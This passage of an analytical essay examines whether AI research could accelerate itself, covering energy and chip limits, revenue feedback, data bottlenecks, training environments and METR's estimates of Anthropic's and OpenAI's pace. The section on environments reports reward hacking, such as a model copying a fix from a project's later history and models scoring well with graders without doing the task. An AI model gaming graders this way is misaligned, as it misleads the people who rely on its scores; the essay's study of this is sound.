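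Landauer's limit doesn't account for price or for moving data between parts of a chip, which is Dettmers's main concern. The 200-fold estimate is more relevant to his argument because it concerns the kind of chips manufacturers make now. Even that improvement might take a long time, but it would be much larger than the minor refinements he expects.

The estimate for chip production starts from energy. AI used perhaps 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity when Davidson and colleagues wrote. They suppose that this share could rise a hundredfold, and that covering much of the Earth with solar panels could raise total energy capture about 3,000-fold. Together, these would increase the energy available to AI 300,000-fold, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the sun's output from space would add nine more. These are physical limits, so they don't predict what people will build. The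 IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, which is about half of one order of magnitude.

### Revenue as a feedback loop

AI can get more chips without building them, because the companies that sell it can spend their revenue on chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more compute, which makes AI more capable. Economic growth also produces more data to learn from. The loop can run through a whole economy or a single company, and they regard the company version as plainly at work already. The IEA notes that major AI model providers reported a fivefold rise in revenue over a year.

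On a fixed stock of chips, software has to sustain the acceleration alone. With the economic loop, three effects add up, and progress accelerates if

software loop + revenue spent on training compute and data + revenue spent on research compute > 1

Each term measures roughly how large a further gain a small gain in AI produces after one pass through the loop, as a fraction of the original gain, allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose the three terms are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.15. With the software loop alone, progress would slow down, but the three terms add up to 1.05, so it accelerates. If better AI raised revenue only half as much, the second and third terms would halve, the sum would fall to about 0.88, and progress would slow down. These numbers are invented, and several of the real ones are unknown.

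Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give a general theory of this condition, in which growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* expresses the same idea in money terms. Each dollar spent on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output, whether goods, services or research. In today's economy, each extra machine adds less output than the last because there are not enough people to work with them. AI weakens this effect wherever it can replace those people.

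The economic loop can run even if AI only fills gaps. A model that answers customers' letters as well as an average clerk extends no frontier, but its revenue could still fund the next, larger model. Dettmers himself expects AI to spread through the whole economy and raise productivity, which would strengthen the loop. He would presumably answer that each improvement now costs too much for any plausible revenue to keep up.

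Turning money into computing power also takes time. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of most of their calculations, partly because they expect these loops to be slower. The IEA says that investment in data centres has outgrown what technology companies can pay for themselves. Its pace will therefore depend on lenders and shareholders, who may lose patience before the returns arrive.

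### Waiting for power and memory

Higher spending can take a long time to produce working data centres. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected that figure to rise by another 75% in 2026. Yet the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) kept its central forecast of data-centre electricity demand in 2030 close to the previous year's forecast, because shortages of equipment and grid connections had worsened as spending rose.

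The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, describes the same constraints. It projects that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed the peak demand that local grids can support, and the IEA does not expect companies to build all of them. It also reports shortages of advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment, which it expects to last for years.

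Some companies have nevertheless built quickly. The IEA tracks 93 large AI data centres, whose estimated capacity rose tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts in September 2026 and should reach about 50 gigawatts when they are finished. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that a large data centre or renewable power plant takes one to five years to build, while new transmission lines can take three to five times as long. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post on the outlook, gives waiting times of one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines.

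Companies can try to avoid the grid by generating power on site, but this has not solved the problem. They have proposed 70 gigawatts of such capacity at data centres but are building only 5.6. A site that relies on its own gas plant has to wait for turbines and, according to the IEA, install 30% to 70% more capacity than it needs, because the load varies and the supply must not fail.

Memory and packaging are also among the few areas where Dettmers still expected chips to improve. But the IEA describes a shortage, not an end to technical progress. High-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need, will probably remain scarce until at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers can build more factories, and the IEA thinks electricity demand could rise faster after 2030 as such investments ease the shortage.

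Until then, energy may slow the growth of computing power considerably. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that is a measure of computing power, five more years would multiply it by almost 400. With only three times the electricity, each joule would have to power about 130 times as much computation, which would use up most of the 200-fold improvement that Epoch AI considers possible for current kinds of chip. Chip designers seem very unlikely to manage that by 2030, so either the stock of chips will grow more slowly or data centres will need much more power than the IEA expects. This would constrain a software explosion least, because it could run on chips that companies already own and have connected to the grid.

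## Would faster AI research make AI better at everything?

A software explosion on chips a company already owns could take place almost entirely inside its data centres. Many forecasts assume that the resulting AI would soon surpass people at everything, from law to weapons design. Dettmers expects no explosion at all. An intermediate possibility is that AI research accelerates sharply while AI's other abilities improve slowly, one gap at a time. AI would then extend the efficiency frontier but still need years to catch up with ordinary professionals in much of their work.

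### Which abilities feed the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by dividing AI's capabilities into narrow ones, which help to find better algorithms, and broad ones, which produce economic output. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities, because better algorithms make AI better at finding algorithms even if it gets no better at running a hospital ward.

Whether broad capabilities accelerate as well depends on how much of each gain in efficiency reaches them. If a 1% gain in efficiency always raises broad capabilities by the same percentage, the two speed up together. If that percentage shrinks as efficiency rises, they can come apart. Cunningham and colleagues call the rate at which the percentage changes a superelasticity. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

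strength of the research loop + superelasticity > 1

The strength of the loop is the percentage by which the pace of new improvements rises when efficiency rises by 1%. Suppose it is 1.2, enough for a runaway in efficiency, and the superelasticity is −0.3, so their sum is 0.9. After ten doublings of efficiency, efficiency would be growing four times as fast as it was at the start, while broad capabilities would be growing half as fast as they were. These invented numbers illustrate how a laboratory could have an explosion in efficiency with little effect on the rest of the economy.

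The percentage might shrink if ordinary scaling is enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms while a shortage of data holds back its other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks.

Their best guess for AI's abilities as a whole is a superelasticity near zero. They assume that better algorithms act like extra compute, and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute. But the index combines benchmarks, which tend to cover tasks that can be scored, so it may leave out the abilities in dispute.

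Cunningham and colleagues admit that their clean division is a strong simplification. They expect a narrow acceleration to come before a broad one. The narrow one would cover most things that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. Computational chemistry might produce new materials while messier fields progress slowly.

### Growth spurts

The research loop may also stall, because AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes, and their compute costs add up. Efficiency is the inverse of cost, so

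1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, A₂ is the efficiency of the process that AI helps to improve, and A₁ is the efficiency of the other process. However large A₂ becomes, the other process still takes 1/A₁ in compute, so A cannot exceed A₁. How much A can rise depends on the share of compute that the improved process used at the start.

| Improvement in A₂ | Overall gain if that process took half the compute | Overall gain if it took 90% |
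|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 9.2 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 10 times |

This is Amdahl's law again, applied to computation instead of teams. In the middle column, a tenfold improvement reduces the process's share of the compute from half to 9%. A further 1% improvement in that process then raises overall efficiency by only 0.09%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. A spurt also ends when a process reaches its natural ceiling, as chip kernels may soon do.

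The formula understates progress because it holds A₁ fixed. In practice, people would keep working on the neglected process, and a laboratory would have good reason to move staff to it. Somebody might also find a training method that doesn't need that process. So a spurt would probably be followed by slower progress rather than a complete stop.

### Does AI get good only at what it practises?

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, develops the worry about data in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He accepts that superintelligence is possible and that AI may soon automate AI research, but he doubts that a data centre cut off from the economy could then produce AI that is good at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed argues that an AI that improved itself in isolation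 would raise its test scores without improving equally at the tasks those tests stand for.

Reed assumes that AI becomes good at what it can practise. Much of that practice now happens in training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts a task and an automatic grader scores the attempt. He points to Mechanize, a company that builds these environments for leading laboratories. He says each one takes an engineer a week and fixes a single observed failure. If practice at one task made models much better at others, he reasons, companies would need less of this piecemeal work.

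Mechanize's description of the job confirms most of these facts. One engineer is responsible for each task from the idea to the final checks, a typical task takes roughly a week, and it is often most efficient to start from a specific weakness in current models. But aiming at failures has another explanation. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people from environment companies and AI laboratories for Epoch AI, explain that a model learns by comparing its better and worse attempts at a task, so it learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Builders would therefore have to look for weaknesses even if every skill transferred perfectly.

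Mechanize also makes software tasks, and Reed says that AI has progressed faster in programming than elsewhere. Evidently, AI can progress quickly even when companies patch one failure at a time, if they can pay for enough patches. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Barber and Denain also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, which would buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each.

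The evidence on transfer is thin. Karpathy wrote that models trained on a wide range of checkable tasks spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning. Those strategies could help with many other tasks. But the founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer less well than others. Dario Amodei is the best-known defender of transfer. In Reed's account of a podcast interview, Amodei compared reinforcement learning to the time of GPT-2, when models picked up general skills by predicting varied text. Reed finds the analogy weak, and thought in May 2026 that companies should have been able to demonstrate such transfer by then. The mathematical discoveries that followed don't show whether skills transfer to tasks that are hard to check, because a computer can check proofs.

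### The missing data

Reed's next premise is that AI companies lack the data to practise most tasks. He guesses that if the Internet had never existed, getting AI to program as well as it does now would take tens of billions of hours of human work. He thinks most tasks lack the kind of data that the Internet provides for programming. Programmers leave behind the code itself, but negotiators and executives leave mainly descriptions and advice. Learning from these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says Claude writes persuasively about strategy in the tabletop game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

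This contrast seems exaggerated for office work. Companies hold plenty of records of their staff at work, and Reed himself says that the owners of such data have more power than they realise. AI companies have to obtain these existing data. Barber and Denain describe partnerships with Benchling for work in biology and with Shopify and Stripe for shopping, as well as simulated copies of Excel and Slack in which models practise office tasks. Reed's premise is stronger for rare, high-stakes work such as winning a war, since no company could assemble thousands of complete records of how to do it.

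Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports Tom Davidson's reply that automated researchers would probably find out fairly soon how to make AI learn from little data. Such learning is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo needed for its driverless cars. If one AI could quickly learn law, Pokémon and drug prediction, it would probably have mastered a general method of learning. That method would transfer to new fields even though legal knowledge doesn't, and a small sample of real tasks might be enough to confirm that it worked.

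Cunningham and colleagues mention a similar way for narrow progress to become broad. A system built to raise benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use.

Reed argues that past gains in efficiency came mostly from better data, so research has a weak record of producing algorithms that learn from less data. He adds that even a superb algorithm would learn nothing without data. He also doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which learning algorithm was best without testing the candidates on a varied set of real problems.

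The last answer looks too strong. A laboratory could train a system on some fields and test it on others it had held back. Success would be decent evidence of general learning, at least for digital work. The point about having no data is right for an AI that never leaves the data centre, but a company could send it out to learn. If it needed only 20 hours in each new job, Reed's slow and expensive deployment would take only weeks. The driving example makes Davidson's case look stronger than it is, though, because the teenager has already spent some 16 years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do.

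Davidson also appeals to market incentives. He told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way", and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Reed replied with the example of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Even if every employee there wore a camera and narrated their work, he expects that a lab would need months of recordings and that its first attempt to use them would fail. He expects many such delays to lengthen a takeoff by several years.

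Self-driving cars are the best precedent for his view. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Transformer cites, point out that driverless cars followed a similar path but took decades, because safety and practical limits slowed each round of learning. The comparison fits surgery and factory work better than bookkeeping, where mistakes are rarely fatal and a company can try thousands of copies of an AI at once.

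In Transformer, Reed extends his argument to AI research itself. He says that running huge computing clusters and choosing good experiments also take experience, and that much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. If he is right, the narrow loop would also be slow. But a laboratory that does AI research produces new records of it every day. Reed makes the same point about programming, where he says Anthropic benefits from being its own customer.

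### Could AI build its own practice?

Automated researchers could also make the missing environments themselves. In Transformer's account of the *AI 2027* scenario, AI does this within months of automating its own research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI could help design future environments, and note that people are only beginning to learn how to build good ones.

Some of this is already happening. Mechanize's engineers spend most of their time directing coding agents, and the company has automated parts of task creation. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an overview of systems that produce environments in bulk, finds that these systems follow the same eight steps. In one of its examples, an agent handles a simulated customer's request to return an item. The agent has to follow a written policy, look up the order and issue a refund. A grader, described in the overview as the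 most important part, checks whether the shop's database ends up in the right state.

Most of the labour also goes into the grader. At Mechanize, engineers usually find it easy to come up with an idea and a first version of the grader, then spend most of the week making the grader fair and reliable. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program may look up the repaired version in the project's later history. A LessWrong post, *some thoughts on the environment problem in agent training*, adds that when a company runs an environment ten million times, people can't check it by hand. If most of those runs are impossible to complete, training may even make the model worse.

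Environment builders disagree about what limits them. Peter McIntyre, who runs the environment company Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that there are only so many top experts to hire, and that rushing produces "slop". One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. AI could relieve a shortage of checking sooner than a shortage of expertise, because checking a task an expert has written takes less knowledge than writing it.

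Reed objects that AI can't grade what it doesn't yet understand. He cites a finding about SWE-Bench, a test in which AI repairs real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. A model can therefore raise its score without producing more code that anyone would use. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a similar problem in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wants, and it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's judgement, but it is the kind of failure Reed predicted.

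A flawed grader can still be useful. More than half of the accepted SWE-Bench solutions were good enough for the maintainers, and a company could correct its grader by comparing a sample of the grader's results with the maintainers' judgments. This requires some real-world feedback, but far less than doing every task in the real world would.

Reed's other argument against simulation comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, customers' preferences between products only emerge as they buy, so even a perfect simulator would lack the inputs. Reed compares this to the board game Twilight Imperium, where the strategy he has planned for weeks is useless about five minutes into the game.

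This argument is persuasive about markets, elections and wars, but it has little bearing on whether a drug binds to a protein, which an experiment can establish. Human experts lack the same information about markets, so an AI could extend the human frontier in business by guessing better than they do, even if it couldn't predict what customers will want.

AI companies are not cut off from the economy. Barber and Denain note that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can turn its users' data into training tasks. Reed's argument is therefore more useful for predicting how fast AI will improve than for showing a limit on how far it can. Transformer concludes that the two sides mainly disagree about timing. One expects AI to start transforming the world within months of automating its own research, and the other thinks the necessary advances may take five years, 20 years or longer.

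### How uneven is AI in late 2026?

If practice matters as much as Reed thinks, AI should remain much better at some things than others. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* by giving 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

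The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and across all the variants in a family, their average fell to 86%. Compounding errors explain much of that drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time will give four right answers in a row only about 89% of the time. The drop still matters for anyone who wants to leave AI unsupervised, because an agent that misreads one screen in thirty will often fail at a long task, even if it does the hard steps very well.

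Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with these questions than with text. Kelly and colleagues included an original question only if at least one of five models answered it incorrectly in May or June 2026. The test therefore shows where the remaining errors are, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

Other tests show the same weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on puzzles about everyday scenes. It attributed 53% to visual perception, 41% to wrong inferences about something not directly visible, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of them made the same kind of mistake. Gaps in similar training data could explain this overlap, as Reed would expect, but so could similar designs.

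*HumanSightBench* (2026) shows that a better model need not be better at everything. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities, but the Chinese model Qwen-3.8-Max beat it at perceiving colour. The eight models tested before Astra all failed the same 62% of counting questions in each of three runs.

AI does well on some visual tasks, however. In *FlowBench* (2026), which tests judgements about where things are after something has moved, GPT-6 Astra was right on 86% of questions such as how many objects lie within a certain distance, while people were right on 71%. The comparison is rough because the model and the people answered different selections of questions. The models tested had no module built for handling three dimensions, which suggests that general training can sometimes produce a skill without one.

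These tests measure how uneven AI is at one moment, but the dispute is about whether its weaker abilities will improve faster as AI research speeds up. A model could be very uneven and still improve quickly at everything. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on the exam in six months, so at least some of the gaps are closing. It doesn't explain whether the models became better at seeing in general or developers trained them on similar questions. Google has also invited the public to submit everyday questions that today's models still get wrong. If later models improved just as much on new kinds of questions that no developer had trained them for, that would be evidence against Reed.

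## Is AI progress already sustaining its own acceleration?

Despite its uneven abilities, AI already does much of the research at the companies that build it. In 2026 those companies released figures that many people took as a sign that AI progress now feeds itself. Such figures can bear on three different claims:

- AI does more of the research than before.
- AI progress is faster than before.
- AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing.

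Self-sustaining acceleration means speeding up on fixed inputs, and neither automation nor a faster pace is enough to establish it. A laboratory could hand nearly all its programming to AI and gain little speed because its experiments still have to wait for chips. It could also double its speed because investors paid for more chips, or double it with AI's help and then slow down again as ideas got harder to find.

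### AI's share of the work

Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its software. In an October securities filing, Anthropic put the share for September at over 90%. The company estimated that Claude led under 1% of its research and development in February and 26% in August.

The amount of code has grown even faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents. The paper cautions that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. By the third quarter, according to the filing, the figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two baselines differ slightly, but code per engineer seems to have grown about fivefold in one quarter. No estimate of the pace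 of Anthropic's progress rose nearly as much.

One reason is that people use more code when producing it takes less effort. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day, and AI now adds 900 lines of extra tests, charts and small tools. AI's share of the code is 90% and output is ten times as high, but the team may finish its research only a little sooner. Similarly, the 26% figure measures how much of the work Claude led, but not how much longer people would have taken without Claude, or whether the work was delaying anything else.

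Code counts may still be informative. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and applies several standard economic models. In all of them, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and his assumption is doubtful if AI writes wordier code than people do. Even if Kwa is right, researchers who get twice as much done do not double the pace of research when experiments also need chips.

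### How much faster is progress?

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a more direct measure of progress. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous high and ahead of the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month.

Epoch AI found that the index had sped up once before, around the time reasoning models appeared, as had two of three other measures. Over the same few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering. These changes can explain the acceleration without much AI help in research. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had possibly not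 trained models for such restrictive conditions.

The best evidence of a recent acceleration comes from METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

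Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two more reasons for caution. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much AI has improved generally. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

The result depends partly on three models that Anthropic finished between July and October and has not released. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. With the unreleased models included, a lasting change of pace fits better. But the line is still straight, though twice as steep as before, and it would have to keep getting steeper to show that progress keeps accelerating.

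METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up is harder to check than the speed-up itself. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR rejected new staff, new data and a research breakthrough as explanations because they might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. This is reasonable but incomplete, since a series of smaller breakthroughs could have sustained the acceleration, as could the growth in experimental compute that Tadepalli suspects. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agrees that AI speeds up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much. He defends the redactions by arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster.

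Anthropic treats two years of progress in one year as a warning threshold that calls for stricter safety measures. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's public risk report in August described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Crossing it would show that progress had become fast, whatever the reason, but not whether the pace could keep rising with fixed inputs.

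### A steep fall in pretraining loss

Evidence of an even larger change appeared in November. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing major mathematical results about 0.76.

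*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Until February 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have implied a slowdown, because each equal reduction in loss normally takes more compute than the last.

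Part of the contrast arises because loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI improved its models in that period mainly through reasoning and other post-training. Loss fell by about 0.08 in the roughly one year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The recent pace is about twice that, which is still fast but much less dramatic than a sevenfold increase.

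gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore suggests that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of mostly human research at once, and used computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model at the start of the steep fall as the result of two years of research. The post criticises METR's analysis for leaving this explanation out.

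OpenAI gives a similar explanation in a footnote. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. This is fairly strong evidence that self-improvement doesn't explain the whole sevenfold change, since OpenAI knows how it built the models and has a strong incentive to advertise AI that improves itself. If catching up is the main cause, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare chips. If the fall continues with little growth in compute, AI's contributions will become a more likely cause.

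The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces, which affects the score. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the change.

Even a perfect measurement of loss would be hard to translate into ability. Some of the text is unpredictable, so loss can't fall to zero, but nobody knows how low it can go. Suppose the floor is 0.6. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 then removes a third of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.7 to 0.65, though half as large, removes half of it. Ability could therefore be accelerating even if loss falls in a straight line, and a flattening line might not mean that progress had slowed. Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning,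 as Kaplan stressed when he published Anthropic's falling loss curve in reply.

Pachocki thinks AI could bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession, as soon as 2027. He bases this on the sudden change in mathematics, though he acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments. This is a forecast of what AI will contribute, so the curve up to November 2026 can't confirm it.

### Why 15% is the threshold

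Cunningham and colleagues tried in September to estimate the strength of the feedback loop directly. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate each quantity as follows:

- **Returns to research: about 1.** This is r from the simplest growth model. It comes to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year.
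- **Capability gained from better algorithms: about 6.5.** Across many models, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold, which is about 4.5 points for each doubling. The calculation again treats better algorithms as extra compute.
- **Research gained per unit of capability: unknown.** There is almost no direct evidence for this quantity, so they solve for it. It has to be above 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15.

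The loop is therefore strong enough if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. At the threshold, where each point raises research productivity by 15%, this nearly doubles research productivity. When r is 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research, so the two effects roughly cancel out and progress holds its pace. Above 15%, each doubling takes less time than the last.

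### Where the 9% comes from

To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released with the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, and assume that AI gave engineers no speed-up at that time. In a survey for the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09.

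At 9%, doubling efficiency raises research productivity by about half, but the next doubling needs twice as much research as the last. It would take about a third longer if staff and chips stayed fixed.

A loop of this strength can still make progress much faster. The three quantities multiply to about 0.6, so each gain leads to another about 0.6 times as large, then to one 0.36 times as large, and so on. Including the original gain, the total is about 2.5 times the original. If a company kept adding staff and chips at a steady rate, the loop would eventually make efficiency grow at least twice as fast as it would with the same inputs and no help from AI. METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast is therefore compatible with a loop well below the threshold. If the company stopped adding staff and chips, progress would gradually slow.

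### What would move the two numbers?

The starting point of the 9% estimate is fairly secure. A controlled study found that early-2025 AI made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer over their tasks, but starting the calculation with that slowdown instead of no effect would raise the result only to 10%. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that some of the same developers were now 18% faster with AI, though the confidence interval included no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher, because some of the developers and tasks that benefit most had dropped out of the experiment.

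The fourfold gain is much less certain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes it to mean that AI helps as much as making every technical employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, and calls that very unlikely. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI doubled the value of their work in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overrate AI's help. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

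The calculation also assumes that research speeds up as much as engineers' productivity rises. Under Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold gain in labour only about doubles the pace of research, which again gives about 4% or 5% per point, even if the survey was accurate.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and acceleration depends on the gain from the latest point. Suppose AI doubled productivity over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9%, but the recent gain would be 19% a point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, because GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-4 did, while GPT-2 was hardly more useful to them than GPT-1.

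Later surveys suggest the same, though they are poor evidence. In October, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain that staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that doubling were real and the newer model scored less than five points higher, the gain would exceed 15% per point. Infobae notes that METR gave these informal Slack polls very little weight, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company.

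The threshold is just as uncertain as the estimate, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list several published rates. If research effort still triples every year, they imply the following thresholds:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | What the rate covers | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 18% |
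| 3-fold | Pretraining, the rate they use | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages, a higher estimate | 7% |

With the highest rate, the loop would already be strong enough at 9%. One reason to prefer a rate that covers all stages is that the index tests finished models. But research effort may have grown more than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort grew fivefold a year, the 3-fold rate would imply a threshold of about 23%.

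Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the gain per point without surveys. Older work on how training and inference compute can replace each other implies that one more point is worth about 15% to 30% more AI workers. The gain for research as a whole is that figure multiplied by the share of the research budget that goes to running AI. To reach the threshold, that share would have to exceed half the budget if the figure is 30%, and be the entire budget if it is 15%. No laboratory publishes the share, but OpenAI's coding AI can't have used more than 1% of the company's research compute before the 100-fold rise, or it would now be using more than 100%.

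This calculation suggests that a loop above the threshold is unlikely in the first half of 2026, though it relies on 2023 data about much weaker models. The survey-based estimate agrees, and its most likely errors would overstate the loop's strength. The main reason to doubt this conclusion is the high estimate of algorithmic progress. Like the share of Tadepalli's simulations that ended in a runaway (49%), the answer depends on inputs that laboratories could measure but outsiders can only guess.

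### What laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could share. Their priorities are data on how fast algorithms improve inside laboratories, how research budgets are split between people and the various uses of compute, and how much AI contributes to technical advances.

| Measurement | What it would help to reveal |
|---|---|
| Training compute of each model since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing |
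| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | How fast human research effort is growing |
| Spending on experiments, by research area and year | How much a shortage of chips limits research |
| Spending on running AI for research | How much a better model adds to research effort |
| Total research spending, with an index of the prices paid | How fast all research inputs together are growing |
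| Efficiency gains at several model sizes | Whether better algorithms depend on larger training runs |
| AI's results on real training problems, alone and with people | How much AI can discover by itself |
| Revenue, and how the cost of raising money responds to better AI | How strongly the economic loop feeds back into research |

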